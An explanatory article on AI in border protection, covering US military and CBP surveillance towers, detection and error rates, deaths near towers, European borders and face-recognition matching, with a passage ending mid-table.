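# Military and national-security AI in border protection: biometric surveillance, prediction and human control

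## Borders, armed forces and the decisions AI now enters

Border protection is how a state controls who and what enters its territory. Police, customs officers, coast guards and soldiers share this work, and they spend most of their time watching, checking and deciding whom to stop. Over roughly the past decade, governments have used artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing share of the watching and checking. AI here means software that can pick out a walking person in camera footage, compare a face with a photograph, forecast where people will cross, or keep a gunsight on a moving drone.

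Border protection includes both policing and defence. *Border policing* deals with people as travellers, migrants, asylum seekers or suspects. Officers check those who cross, look for smuggled goods and hear claims for protection. *Border defence* deals with threats from another state or an armed group, such as infiltrators, hostile drones or an invading army. An airport passport hall is almost purely a place of policing, while the fortified line between North and South Korea is almost purely one of defence. The difference matters most when someone uses force. A police officer may kill only as a last resort to protect life, while a soldier at war may attack military targets under certain conditions. The law of war applies only in armed conflict, so a soldier guarding a peaceful border generally has no more right to shoot than a police officer.

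Armed forces can defend territory and support civilian policing on the same stretch of border. General Gregory Guillot heads US Northern Command, the military headquarters responsible for defending US territory. In *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot*, Guillot (2026) told the Senate that the president had given his forces both a military mission to seal the border with Mexico and the task of assisting the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the civilian department in charge of border policing. The two roles met in June 2025, when, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Troops begin detaining immigrants in national defense zone at border*, a military team went to meet three people who had crossed the barrier, told them to sit down, and held them for about three minutes until Border Patrol agents came to arrest them.

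On the US side of the border with Mexico, soldiers are using air-defence equipment against drones that, for now, mostly serve as lookouts for smugglers. Vincent (2026) reported in *Task force says drone threats on US-Mexico border increasingly linked to human* that Joint Task Force-Southern Border, the military force there, detected at least 378 drones in the month to 22 September 2026. Its commander, Major General Curtis Taylor, attributed 95 to 98 percent of the drone activity to reconnaissance for human trafficking and said his force had not yet seen a lethal drone there.

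### From detection to action

A border decision of either kind has five steps: detect, identify, assess, decide and act. AI is now used in all five, but it is much more established in some than in others.

To **detect** is to notice that a person, vehicle or aircraft is present, without knowing who or whose it is. Autonomous surveillance towers on the US-Mexico border do this with software that monitors the sensor feeds and alerts an agent when something looks like a person or a vehicle. Border Patrol would also like these alerts to launch drones. Rahman (2026), in *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border*, described procurement records for drones that would take off within five minutes of an alert and use AI to follow several targets at once, though the agency had not decided to buy any.

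To **identify** someone is to establish who they are. Biometric identification does this using a bodily measurement, such as a face, fingerprint or iris. It can be a one-to-one check, which compares a traveller with a single record, such as her passport photo, or a one-to-many search, which compares her with every record in a database. Face-matching cameras at US ports of entry are a common example.

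To **assess** is to judge what the person or event means. Officers may consult a watchlist, which names people they have orders to stop, question, refuse or detain. They may also use a risk score, a number or flag that ranks a traveller, vehicle or place by how likely it seems to be a threat. The US Army is building a tool to assess places, a forecasting model described in *Advancing the frontline* (Mills, 2026). It is meant to predict for commanders which parts of the border will need radar units or reaction forces.

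To **decide** is to choose a response, such as to admit, question, refuse or detain someone, send a patrol, or open fire. Mills wrote that once the Army's model is mature, its forecasts will help generate recommended courses of action for the task force's leaders. The leaders would still choose, but software would have helped draw up their options.

To **act** is to carry out the choice. One AI tool for this step is Smart Shooter's rifle sight, which tracks a drone so that a soldier can shoot it down. Baehr (2025) reported that US soldiers tested it with live fire in Germany. DefenseScoop's *Lack of counter-drone tech to cover troops patrolling the southern border* cites a task force spokesperson who said troops on the Mexican border had also used it.

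An error early in the chain carries into the later steps. If a camera links a traveller to the wrong record, the officer who reads that record may reason correctly and still detain the wrong person. Steps can also merge. An automatic gate that stays shut when a face fails to match completes identification, decision and action in about a second, and a person can intervene only if one is stationed beside the gate.

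### Errors, base rates and the human part

A matching system can make a *false match*, treating two different people as the same person, or a *missed match*, failing to link two records of one person. The operator can usually make one error less common, but the other more common, by changing how similar two records must be to count as a match.

How much a false match matters depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of people or events checked that are real targets. Suppose a million travellers pass a camera and ten of them are on a watchlist. The system finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everybody else. Even at that low error rate, it produces about 1,000 false alarms and nine true ones, so an officer who stops a flagged traveller has the wrong person more than 99 times in 100. This problem recurs in border protection because terrorists, infiltrators and armed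 smugglers are all rare among the people near a border.

A human check is the usual remedy, and its strength depends on the person's role. When a human is *in the loop*, the system needs that person's approval for each action. A human *on the loop* can only watch the system and stop it. A human *out of the loop* takes no part once the system is on. An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

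A person can formally approve a decision without having real control over it. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, which is known as *automation bias*, and an officer who has seconds per case may have little else to go on. Diplomats and lawyers therefore speak of *meaningful human control*, meaning control by a person who has the information, time, authority and means to decide otherwise. States disagree over the wording, and such control is hard to test for.

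People often fear that losing that control will lead to a killing, but the worry extends to any *uncompromising decision*, lethal or not. This is a decision that a person or machine carries out with no room for exception, appeal or mercy.

Suppose a woman arrives at a land crossing and a camera wrongly matches her face to a stranger's entry on a watchlist. The officer has orders to refuse anyone who matches. Nobody compares the two photographs, and she cannot see or contest the entry, so she turns back. She may only miss a holiday, but if she was fleeing someone, she may now be in danger, and the system will still record a routine refusal.

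Suppose a thermal camera detects a figure near a border fence at night, and the standing order is to fire on anyone within fifty metres of the fence. The figure might be an infiltrator or a farmer looking for a stray animal. A guard might find out by walking closer or shouting. If a gun fires on the detection alone, nobody has the chance to check, and a later review cannot undo the shot.

Neither kind of decision requires a computer. The Marshall Project (2026) recalled the killing of Esequiel Hernández, an 18-year-old US citizen whom a US Marine shot near the Texas border in 1997. Hernández was out with his goats and a rifle, and the Marines, who were on a concealed anti-drug patrol, said he had fired towards them. People made every decision that led to his death, so human involvement does not guarantee restraint. The case for human control has to rest on what the person can learn and is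 free to do before acting.

### From jungle sensors to autonomous towers

The idea of automated border surveillance came out of the Vietnam War. From 1967, US forces dropped acoustic and seismic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the routes through Laos by which North Vietnam supplied its troops in the south. Aircraft relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where computers helped calculate the position and speed of truck convoys, and controllers sent bombers to attack them. The system detected traffic, but it was unclear how much it stopped, and intelligence analysts heavily discounted the Air Force's claims of trucks destroyed. In the early 1970s, the US Border Patrol began planting related sensors along the Mexican border.

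Buried sensors could detect footsteps but could not distinguish migrants from cows, so agents had to go and look. SBInet, which DHS hired Boeing to build in 2006, was meant to fix this with a "virtual wall" of towers whose radar and cameras would give agents a shared live picture of the whole border. Wind and other weather caused false detections, the work ran late, and DHS cancelled the programme in January 2011 after spending about $1 billion to cover 53 miles of the border in Arizona.

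President George W. Bush called up the National Guard, the part-time military force of the US states, to assist border agents from 2006 to 2008 (Congressional Research Service, 2018).

In 2018 Border Patrol tried its first autonomous towers near San Diego. Their hardware was similar to SBInet's, but their new software distinguishes people and vehicles from animals and blowing brush on its own, so an agent doesn't have to watch a screen. The Marshall Project described one such tower as a shiny pole, perhaps 30 feet high, with long-range video and thermal and infrared sensors. *Trump administration's $46 billion 'smart wall' races ahead on the US-Mexico border* (Santana, 2026) describes a rapid build-out of steel fencing combined with sensors and cameras, which now includes towers of this kind.

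### The armed forces on the US-Mexico border

Northern Command has helped DHS at the border for nearly two decades, mostly by answering requests for assistance (Edwards, 2025, *CPE-IEW&S Systems Bolster Southern Border Security*). The present mission is larger and has a different basis. In January 2025 President Trump declared a national emergency at the southern border and directed the Department of Defense, which his administration now calls the Department of War, to help DHS obtain complete operational control of the border. Northern Command set up the joint task force that March (Vincent, 2026, *Cartel drone ops on the U.S.-Mexico border 'get more creative every day'*), and officials describe its help to DHS as "non-law enforcement assistance".

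That phrase matters because the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars federal troops from enforcing civilian law. In April 2025 the president got around much of this restriction by ordering the transfer of federal border land to the military. Just Security's *The New "National Defense Area" at the Southern Border* explained how this works. The land, at first part of a 60-foot-wide strip, legally becomes part of a military base. Commanders have long had authority to keep intruders off their bases, so soldiers may hold anyone who steps onto the strip. Migrants who do so also commit an additional crime, punishable by up to six months in prison.

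By August 2026 the government had created six of these National Defense Areas, in California, Arizona, New Mexico and Texas. That month the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Whether the Posse Comitatus Act Prohibits Military Personnel from Making Arrests Outside* (2026) that soldiers may also arrest trespassers who have just left a zone but are still in its immediate vicinity.

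Officials and analysts disagree on whether this work is policing or defence. Guillot told the Senate that his troops take no direct part in civilian law enforcement and only detain trespassers until the police can collect them. According to Just Security's analysis, the zones move the military from indirectly supporting law enforcement to carrying it out. The three-minute detention of June 2025 fits either description. The Justice Department reasons in part, in a passage Beck (2026) quoted in *Justice Department Releases Opinion on Military Arrests Near Borders*, that soldiers cannot know in advance who an intruder is or what he intends, so they have a military purpose in catching every intruder. By that argument, not knowing who someone on foot is, at the identify step of the chain, is enough to make that person a matter of defence. The Department of War lists stopping illegal mass migration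 at the southern border among its achievements in defending the country.

The funding is mixed in the same way. *Southern Border Security* (2026), published in July by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, traces its sources. For fiscal year 2025, the Defense Department realigned $1.74 billion from other purposes, 73 percent of it from the programme that maintains and renovates military buildings. It transferred another $608 million from or through its counter-drug account, $442 million of which supported immigration detention. It also drew $300 million from military construction accounts for border barriers, and Congress appropriated a further $1 billion for the mission.

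By 31 March 2026, the department had legally committed $2.64 billion, including $1.45 billion for "border security", a category that includes detection, aviation and intelligence analysis. In fiscal 2026 the accountants began recording patrols inside the military zones separately from help to DHS, because DHS can be asked to pay for the help but not for the patrols. GAO's categories do not list AI separately, so the cost of the software remains unknown.

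### AI tools of the border task force

At the detect step, the task force relies on military sensors from earlier wars. Edwards described G-BOSS(E), a mast-mounted surveillance system that can detect, classify and track contacts and combines video and sensor data in one display, and a software framework that merges air and ground feeds. It is unclear from the Army's accounts how much of the classifying is done by machine learning and how much by a soldier at the display. Hewitt (2026), in *Joint Task Force–Southern Border deploys cutting edge tech transforming border operations*, described robots the force has added: solar-powered boats that can watch the Rio Grande for up to six months without refuelling, and autonomous supply drones that carry up to 150 pounds.

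The main system for the assess step is Maven Smart System, Palantir software that grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven and gathers many streams of data for commanders. Northern Command's copy is unusual because it includes law-enforcement and Homeland Security data. David Markowitz, the Army's chief data officer, told Breaking Defense for *Border mission drives joint data sharing* (2025) that this is data "the Army could never legally have access to", but that a joint command can obtain it under its own authorities. The Army also sends its data on personnel, equipment and training into the system, so software built for war now holds both police records and military readiness data, whatever legal line separates the two missions elsewhere.

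The forecasting model that Mills described is also going into Maven. Army data scientists began working on it with the task force's analysts in May 2026. Before then, commanders had relied on reports built from week-old data. The model is a regression, a formula that relates the number of detections in each sector to outside factors. As of June 2026, the team was still developing it and had not finished validating it. Its stated goal, "an accuracy rate of three to five standard deviations", is odd because a standard deviation measures how widely numbers scatter, not how often forecasts are right. Until the Army publishes an error rate on crossings that the model has not seen, there is no way to tell whether it predicts better than an experienced agent.

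This inventory will soon be out of date because the military treats the border as a test site. *Southern border is a 'sandbox' for counter-drone tech* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that Guillot called the border "a literal and a figurative sandbox" and invited companies to bring counter-drone equipment for troops to try, which the military would probably buy if it worked.

At the act step, the weapons in the task force's published accounts are for use against drones. They include the rifle sight, jammers and a laser. The military used the laser to shoot down three cartel drones in one week of August 2026, according to *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border* (Stone, 2026). The task force also has *remote-controlled weapon stations*, which are mounted guns that an operator aims and fires from a distance, often with automatic detection and tracking. When *DOD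 systems bolster border security operations* (Atlas, 2025) described them, crews on the border had left the guns off their armoured vehicles and were using the sights as long-range cameras to find people on foot and pass their positions to Border Patrol.

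## Detecting people and vehicles with towers, drones and sensors

The soldiers who scan the US-Mexico border through gunsights add to a much larger civilian surveillance operation. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that includes Border Patrol, has more than 800 surveillance towers on the country's borders. *She died at the San Diego border* (Perlmutter, 2026) describes towers alongside trail cameras, underground movement detectors, drones and blimps in the mountains east of San Diego. CBP plans to build many more towers, all of them autonomous.

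### One alert, step by step

Suppose three people walk north across a desert valley at night, a mile from an autonomous tower. Radar detects them first. It sends out radio waves and measures the echoes. A moving object slightly shifts the frequency of its echo, so walkers stand out from the rocks around them. The radar gives their position and speed, but a few cows would produce much the same readings.

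The tower then turns a camera towards that position. An ordinary long-range video camera can do the job by day, but a thermal camera works better in the dark because it detects heat. Thermal cameras work best when the ground is much colder than a human body. On a summer afternoon, desert soil can be as warm as skin, which makes a person harder to see against it.

Next, a computer runs the picture through a classification model. Engineers train the model on many labelled images until it can score a new image for each category, such as person, animal or vehicle. If the score for "person" passes a set threshold, the system treats the sighting as human. It then starts a *track*, which links successive sightings as one moving object, keeps the camera on that object and alerts an agent. Lowering the threshold would detect more of the people who are hard to see, but it would also cause more false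 alerts about animals such as cows.

Anduril, a defence technology company, has built hundreds of surveillance towers. Their software identifies what is moving, and agents decide whether to investigate, according to the Big Bend Sentinel's *Border Patrol installs new surveillance towers in Big Bend region* (2021). An agent can dismiss an alert, keep watching, or send a patrol. The patrol then has to drive to the spot and search for people who have kept walking.

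"Autonomous" therefore means only that the tower finds and follows people and vehicles by itself. A person decides on the response, and the tower carries no gun, unlike some towers on other borders. This is still a large change from earlier practice. The Los Angeles Times (2018) described an operator in Arizona swivelling a tower's camera by hand until it showed a group hiding behind a tree. An autonomous tower does that searching without an operator, all night and in every direction.

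The agent's control has a gap, though, because she decides only about what the software passes on. If the model labels a person as an animal, no alert goes out and nobody looks at the picture, so the mistake may never be noticed, whereas a false alarm at least reaches an agent. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026), the main article of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review and Times of San Diego, cites current and former Border Patrol agents and officials who described algorithms that mistook groups of people for cattle. The mistake is understandable, since at a distance and at night both can look like a cluster of warm shapes moving slowly in the same direction.

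Some new designs will leave people with even less raw footage to look at. GDIT, General Dynamics' IT division, is offering a tower that recognises images on site. According to Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border*, the tower doesn't need to send full-quality video to human monitors, so it can use a satellite link. Sending less data is useful, especially in remote areas, but it also gives people fewer chances to notice what the model missed.

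The same article quotes Mike Wagner, a GDIT vice president, on how the company's supplier trained its models to tell a cow from a person, and also to pick out a person with a long rifle or a backpack "full of potential contraband". Unlike a rifle, the contents of a backpack are hidden from a camera, so the last label is a guess about the person's intentions, but the agent sees it presented in the same way as the others. This kind of category belongs to the assess step of the chain, even though the vendor sells it as detection.

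The towers are also used for both policing and defence. Popular Science's *A Texas town approved an AI-powered sentry tower for border security* noted that Anduril's Sentry system helps guard Marine Corps bases. The sensors and categories can be the same at a base as at the border, but different people receive the alerts and have different legal powers to respond.

### The American tower programme

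The best public account of the US programme is the *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), published in June by GAO, the congressional auditor. It gives the number of towers in the field as 803 in one passage and 830 in another. *An Explosion of Surveillance Towers is Coming to U.S. Borders* (Gullo, 2026), a critical piece for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, repeats the higher figure. The lower figure is probably right, because CBP plans to add 1,497 towers for a total of about 2,300, and 803 plus 1,497 is 2,300.

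CBP expects to reach the total by March 2034. The earlier target, which GAO calls notional, was 350. CBP officials told GAO they expected about $1 billion of the money for the towers to come from the budget law that Congress passed in July 2025. It will pay for new towers and for upgrading old ones, because CBP plans to make all of them autonomous. Much larger figures, such as the $6 billion for AI towers that Government Technology (2026) reported, probably include other border technology. Officials also said they would need more operating money than they now have planned to maintain what they build.

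According to GAO, the 1,497 new towers are meant for coastal and maritime areas. Most of the evidence about towers comes from deserts and mountains, and it may not apply to cameras watching for small boats from a seaside town, which may also have residents in view. EFF's *California Coastal Community Must Reject CBP's AI-Powered Surveillance Tower* (2026) reviewed the documents for a proposed Anduril tower in San Clemente and quoted a refusal to promise by contract that the tower would stop tracking when a smuggling run moved from the sea into residential streets.

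The tower programme has had no approved *baseline* since DHS created it in 2022 by merging four older programmes. A baseline sets a programme's cost, schedule and performance requirements, and auditors later measure delays and overruns against it. CBP officials blamed changes in funding and instructions to buy autonomous towers, which kept altering the cost and schedule. To make a baseline easier to approve, they proposed leaving out the analysis of whether the programme is affordable. GAO notes that department policy did not yet require a baseline at this stage, which is surprising because the programme already has 803 towers standing. In October 2025 DHS dissolved the office that oversaw its largest purchases, but it had revived at least part of the office by May 2026.

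GAO reports that the existing towers met all three of their required measures, which cover detection, availability and data transmission. Testing for future deployments had not begun. The measures don't cover what happens after a tower sends its data, so a tower can meet all three even if no agent ever responds to its alerts.

CBP has meanwhile run its own test. Commissioner Rodney Scott told lawmakers that four vendors had passed an "autonomy test" and that a second round would follow in a month or two, according to FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border*. Agents and outside validators take part in the testing. This does not necessarily contradict GAO, which mostly describes the programme as of September 2025. But FedScoop gives no pass mark or error rate, so it is hard to know what passing means. A useful result would give the share of walking people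 that a tower misses at each distance, by day and by night, and the number of false alerts it sends in a week.

Vendors' own figures are not enough to work out how often the towers fail. When Anduril (2024) installed its 300th tower, it credited its work with "hundreds of thousands" of autonomously identified incursions that had led to successful outcomes. This figure counts only successes, and a failure rate would also require the number of alerts that agents dismissed and the number of people the towers missed. The number of missed people is very hard to get outside a controlled trial.

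### Alerts and staff minutes

An alert is of little use if no agent has time to respond to it. The calculation below uses invented numbers for a busy night at one Border Patrol station. Six agents work an eight-hour shift, for a total of 2,880 minutes. Each of the station's ten towers sends 30 alerts per shift, and an agent needs one minute to check each alert. Of the 300 alerts, 20 are genuine crossings. Responding to a crossing takes two agents an hour each, or 120 minutes of agent time.

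| | 10 towers | 20 towers | 20 towers with 90% fewer false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts in the shift | 300 | 600 | 96 |
| Minutes spent checking them | 300 | 600 | 96 |
| Minutes left for responses | 2,580 | 2,280 | 2,784 |
| Crossings detected | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Crossings agents can answer | 20 | 19 | 23 |

With ten towers, the station's agents can barely keep up with detected crossings. Adding ten more towers on equally busy ground doubles detections, but agents answer one fewer crossing than before because checking alerts leaves them less time to drive. Software that removes nine in ten false alerts raises the number of answered crossings to 23, but 17 still go unanswered because most of the work is driving and searching, which a better classifier does not shorten. These averages also understate the problem, since crossings tend to cluster in time and an agent who is an hour away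 cannot take the next call.

CBP argued in 2022, in a passage that Washington Technology quoted, that autonomous systems should reduce the number of people needed to monitor surveillance. This claim about monitoring is reasonable, but agents told O'Donnell and Guo that they were stretched too thin to respond to the alerts they got. Successive GAO reports have also found that staffing lagged behind the growth in cameras and sensors.

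Crossings are now far below the level in the example. Rahman gives 98,708 Border Patrol apprehensions on the south-west border in fiscal 2026, or about 270 a day. That is roughly one every three days for each of the 803 towers. The comparison is crude, because some towers are on the northern border and many arrests involve no tower. But it shows how false alerts can outnumber arrests when the base rate of crossings is low. If each tower sent one false alert a day, there would be about three for every arrest. Fewer crossings give agents more time for each genuine alert, but they also make a larger share of alerts false. People who have dismissed many alerts caused by cows become more likely to dismiss the next alert too.

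One proposed solution is a drone that launches on an alert. In November 2026, CBP was still only considering the drones that Rahman described, which would ideally be in the air within three minutes. A drone would send live video and locations to agents, then return to its dock to recharge. In the staffing calculation, it would save minutes in two ways. It could show that a cow had set off the alert, so that no agent had to drive out to check. It could also keep sight of a group behind a hill, so that agents would still have to make the trip but would not have to search on arrival.

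A drone that takes off by itself would also extend what "autonomous" covers. At present, an agent chooses the first action taken in the field after an alert. With these drones, an alert would send an aircraft to follow people before anyone had looked at the picture. This would only add surveillance, but it would be an action based on a detection that no person had confirmed.

### Deaths within range of the towers

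On 8 April 2024, José Morales Bernal, 31, crossed into southern New Mexico on foot, within range of three Anduril surveillance towers. Workers at a landfill saw him before Border Patrol did. He died of exposure 360 feet from the nearest tower. O'Donnell and Guo begin with his case in their account of how often people die where the towers should be able to detect them.

The investigation took 15 months. The reporters combined death records from two humanitarian groups, No More Deaths and Humane Borders, with new records from more than a dozen public agencies. Texas was the hardest part, because each county handles its own death investigations and the state does not put the records online. The reporters asked sheriffs in 17 counties for files and got usable ones from 14, totaling more than 4,000 pages. After dropping cases with too vague a location, they had records of nearly 4,000 deaths going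 back to 2015.

They took the tower locations from EFF's map, which had grown to 585 towers by January 2026. They checked the coordinates against satellite images and compared images from different dates to find out when each tower was built, since a tower built in 2023 could not have detected someone who died in 2019. Greg Hess, who directs the medical examiner's office in Arizona's Pima County, advised them on estimating a date of death from the state of the remains. They used terrain data to estimate whether a hill stood between the tower and the body.

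More than 1,050 people, about a quarter of the cases, died within the advertised range of a tower. More than 110 of them died near Anduril's autonomous towers, which date from 2021 onwards. Nearly two-thirds of the towers analysed had at least one death in range, and most of the deaths were not in blind spots. In a separate count around San Diego, reporters found 138 cases in four years, and the terrain analysis suggested that a camera would have had a clear view of more than half of those places.

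Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers once it receives them, and that an incident near a tower does not mean the tower missed a detection. Hilton Beckham, CBP's assistant commissioner for public affairs, said the towers use AI to detect and classify people, vehicles and animals and to alert agents. Beckham added that the agency judges the technology on detection, coordination of the response, agent safety and mission outcomes. The reporters thought neither reply addressed the substance of their questions.

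Anduril's point is correct but limited. Perlmutter named two possible explanations for such a death: either the system did not detect the person, or it did and officials failed to respond. The second would be a failure of staffing or priorities, and the classifier might have worked perfectly. Agents may also have gone out and found no one. The tower may have been out of order, as 30 percent of the older camera towers were in October 2024, according to an internal memo that NBC News obtained. (CBP officials have since told GAO that the older towers are working more of the time because of spare parts and upgrades.) Or the person may have been lying still under a bush, where a radar that detects movement would miss them.

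"Within range" is also a loose standard. Reason, a US magazine, cited EFF's description of one tower system that can detect and track objects up to 7.5 miles away but helps agents to classify them only up to 3 miles. The ground between 3 and 7.5 miles away makes up 84 percent of the area such a tower covers, and there it can detect movement but is little help in identifying what is moving. Privacy International's *Anduril surveillance towers line up along US-Mexico border* gives a shorter range for Anduril's camera, which can detect a human at 2.8 kilometres, or about 1.7 miles. These limits don't help to explain a death at 360 feet, which is well within all of them.

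The count of deaths near towers also has no denominator. CBP puts towers where it expects people to cross, and people die where they cross, so many deaths would occur near towers even if the towers worked well. To judge the towers, we would need to know how many people in distress crossed the same ground and got help because of an alert. Other policies also affect where people cross. The Texas Tribune's *After El Paso joined Abbott’s border crackdown* (2025) linked a surge in deaths in the New Mexico desert to tougher enforcement on the Texas side. The total is certainly too low in one respect, because about 200 towers are missing from the map.

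Only CBP could settle individual cases, and it doesn't try to. It does not disclose which alerts came in around the time of a death. It has no procedure for checking a death against its list of towers, and sources told the reporters that it had never audited these deaths. It typically deletes footage after 30 days unless someone opens an internal review, and bodies often lie undiscovered for longer than that. Yet according to the tower documents that EFF examined, images used to train the algorithms "should not be deleted", so the agency can evidently store some images for years.

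Graciela Gómez Hernández, a 30-year-old Mexican woman, crossed near San Diego on 14 September 2025 and that afternoon sent her family a voice message saying she could not go on. A General Dynamics tower stood a mile away, with a line of sight to the place where she died, and an Anduril tower stood 1.4 miles away behind a hill. A team collected her remains about two weeks later. If the nearer tower was working, its footage would normally still have existed then, and an hour spent reviewing it might have shown whether the tower or an agent had missed her. Border Patrol did not answer when Perlmutter's team asked whether that tower had been working.

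The investigation establishes that people die in plain view of the towers, in numbers that would need explaining if detection and response worked. It does not establish how often the towers fail to detect people. The agents' accounts suggest that detection and response both fail at times, but nobody outside CBP can say what share of the failures each accounts for.

### Fewer arrests, longer routes

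A tower can also change where people walk. The group that the Los Angeles Times described ran back into Mexico without meeting an agent, because a smuggler's lookout had seen the camera turn towards them and phoned a warning. Border Patrol counted that as a success, but it would not appear in arrest statistics.

Treyger, Robbins and colleagues (2020) tried to measure such effects in *Modeling the Impact of Border-Enforcement Measures*, a RAND study for DHS. They used monthly arrest figures for zones along the south-west border from 2008 to 2019 to estimate what would have happened in each zone without the new equipment. One of their methods, *difference-in-differences*, compares the change in arrests in zones that received a tower with the change over the same months in zones that did not. The other, *synthetic control*, combines several zones without towers into an artificial comparison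 zone whose arrests followed those of the real zone before the tower arrived. If arrests in the two zones then diverge, the tower is a likely cause.

Arrests are an awkward thing to measure, because they are the product of two quantities:

*arrests = people who cross × share of them whom agents catch*

A tower should raise the share of crossers whom agents catch and lower the number of people who cross in that zone. Arrests can therefore fall even as agents get better at catching people. If 100 people cross and agents catch half, they make 50 arrests. If a tower lets agents catch 70 percent but only 60 people cross, they make 42.

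Treyger and colleagues found strong evidence that *integrated fixed towers*, the radar-and-camera towers then standing in Arizona, lowered arrests in their zones. They attributed this mainly to deterrence, but acknowledged that Border Patrol may have moved agents away from zones with towers. Tethered surveillance balloons seemed to raise arrests, which suggests that they did more to help agents spot migrants than to deter them. The fixed towers had a clearer effect on arrests of Central Americans than on arrests of Mexicans. This surprised the researchers, since many Central Americans were coming to ask for asylum and would presumably be less worried about being seen.

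Washington Technology summarised the study as showing that towers hindered agents in apprehending people. That goes further than the finding, since arrests can fall simply because fewer people come. A rejoinder in HSToday, a trade publication on homeland security, fairly objected that a drop in arrests often means the traffic has moved to another area, so it cannot measure how effective a particular technology is. HSToday also noted that CBP uses different kinds of tower on different terrain, which makes comparisons between them risky. The study did not cover the autonomous towers that CBP is now buying.

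A 2025 study in the journal *Political Geography* found that crossers who avoided the surveilled areas lost twice as much water on the alternative routes, according to Washington Technology. Sam Chambers, a geographer at the University of Arizona, has modeled how terrain and towers shape people's routes. He calculated that the routes people take to stay out of view often require more water than they can carry, according to Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier*.

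Boyce, Chambers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Manufacturing Desolation* that US enforcement has for decades tried to redirect crossers into remote desert, and that the desert is remote partly because the government used military and conservation grounds to remove the Indigenous people who lived there.

This research makes the count of deaths near towers harder to interpret. Someone who dies of thirst on a detour will usually die out of the towers' range, and so will not be counted among the 1,050. The nearly 3,000 deaths that the reporters mapped elsewhere may include people whom the towers pushed onto a worse route, but no one can identify them from where their bodies were found. Each new autonomous tower may just lengthen the detour, but if there are enough to cover the detours too, going around them will stop being worthwhile.

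### Greece and Poland

Greece uses similar sensors for a different purpose on its land border with Turkey, which runs mostly along the river Evros. The river is narrow enough to see across, and Greek police have lined it with towers that carry radar and long-range and thermal cameras pointed into Turkey. Software in a control centre helps flag suspicious movement. An alert in Arizona is supposed to lead to an arrest, but on the Evros an operator who spots a group approaching the Turkish bank can have a patrol waiting on the Greek side, which can keep the group from entering at all.

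Early alerts are the main attraction for the police, but they may also be the main danger for someone fleeing persecution, who generally has to reach Greek territory, or at least a Greek official, to ask for protection. In January 2025 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *A.R.E. v. Greece* that Greece had a systematic practice of *pushbacks* from the Evros region, in which officers sent people back to Turkey without hearing their claims. The ruling did not depend on surveillance technology, but it shows that officers can respond to an alert with a pushback, and an earlier alert gives them more time to do so.

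Poland built its system after 2021, when Belarus began helping migrants reach the border, which the Polish government calls a hybrid attack. A steel fence 5.5 metres high runs for 186 kilometres. Along it, Polish border guards operate about 3,000 day and thermal cameras, as well as cables that detect movement at the barrier. Detection is easier here than in a desert because the sensors cover a line instead of a valley. Each alert gives an exact location and a patrol is often minutes away, so fewer alerts should go unanswered.

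Identifying who is at the fence is no easier, and the consequences are greater because soldiers patrol alongside the border guards. In May 2024, a man on the Belarusian side stabbed a Polish soldier through the bars, and the soldier died in June. Most people who come to the fence are migrants, but a thermal camera shows an attacker and an asylum seeker as the same warm shape. In March 2025, Poland suspended the right to claim asylum at this border, with exceptions for groups such as children and pregnant women. A guard therefore has to get close enough to see whether an exception applies before sending anyone back.

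## Face recognition and other biometric checks at border crossings

At an official border crossing, an officer has to establish whether a traveller's passport is hers and whether the state already has a record of her under another name. Officers used to do this by comparing her face with the passport photo and typing her name into a computer. At a growing number of crossings, they now rely on cameras and matching software, which can compare her face with one photograph or with millions.

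### From a photograph to a match

A traveller puts her passport on the reader of an automatic gate, and the gate's camera takes her picture. Software finds the face in the picture, checks that it is sharp and evenly lit, and rotates and crops the picture so that the face is in a standard position.

A neural network then converts the picture into a *template*, typically a list of several hundred numbers. Engineers train the network on photographs of many people, adjusting it until it produces similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people. No single number measures a simple feature such as the width of her nose. The same network makes a second template from the photo stored in her passport's chip.

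Next, the software computes a *similarity score* from the two templates. One common method treats each list as an arrow in space and takes the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

*s = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)*

Here *a* and *b* are the two templates. The score is close to 1 when the arrows point in nearly the same direction, and much lower when the faces have little in common. The gate opens if the score reaches a threshold the operator has set. Otherwise it stays shut and an officer takes over.

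The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-matching algorithms from companies around the world. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide to some of the results, a similarity score is not the probability that two photos show the same person. Some developers' algorithms produce scores from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, and a new version of the same algorithm often needs a new threshold, the score at which two photos count as a match. An operator who updates the software but keeps the old threshold may change the rates of both false matches and missed matches without noticing.

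Raising the threshold reduces the number of impostors the gate accepts but increases the number of rightful passport holders it turns away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at a threshold of 0.70 the gate would accept one impostor in 10,000 and turn away one rightful holder in 1,000. Raising the threshold to 0.80 might cut false matches to one in a million but turn away one rightful holder in 100, because people age, grow beards and move while the camera takes their picture. An airport with 50,000 genuine travellers a day would then send 500 of them to an officer instead of 50. Reducing both errors at once requires a better algorithm or better photographs.

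Fingerprint and iris systems follow the same sequence. A fingerprint template usually records where the ridges end or fork, and an iris template encodes the texture around the pupil. Both systems usually need the person to touch a reader or look into one at close range. A camera can take a usable picture of a face from several metres away without the person's help or knowledge. This makes faces convenient for border agencies, but it is also the reason for most objections to using them.

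### One record or a million

A one-to-many search is harder than a one-to-one check because the algorithm has to reject every wrong record in the database, or *gallery*, and each one is another chance for a false match.

Let *f* be the probability that a comparison between two different people gives a false match. The software rejects one stranger's record correctly with probability 1 − *f*, and all *N* records with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*. The chance of at least one false match is therefore:

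*P = 1 − (1 − f)^N*

With *f* at one in a million, the results for a traveller who is not in the gallery are:

| Records searched | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|
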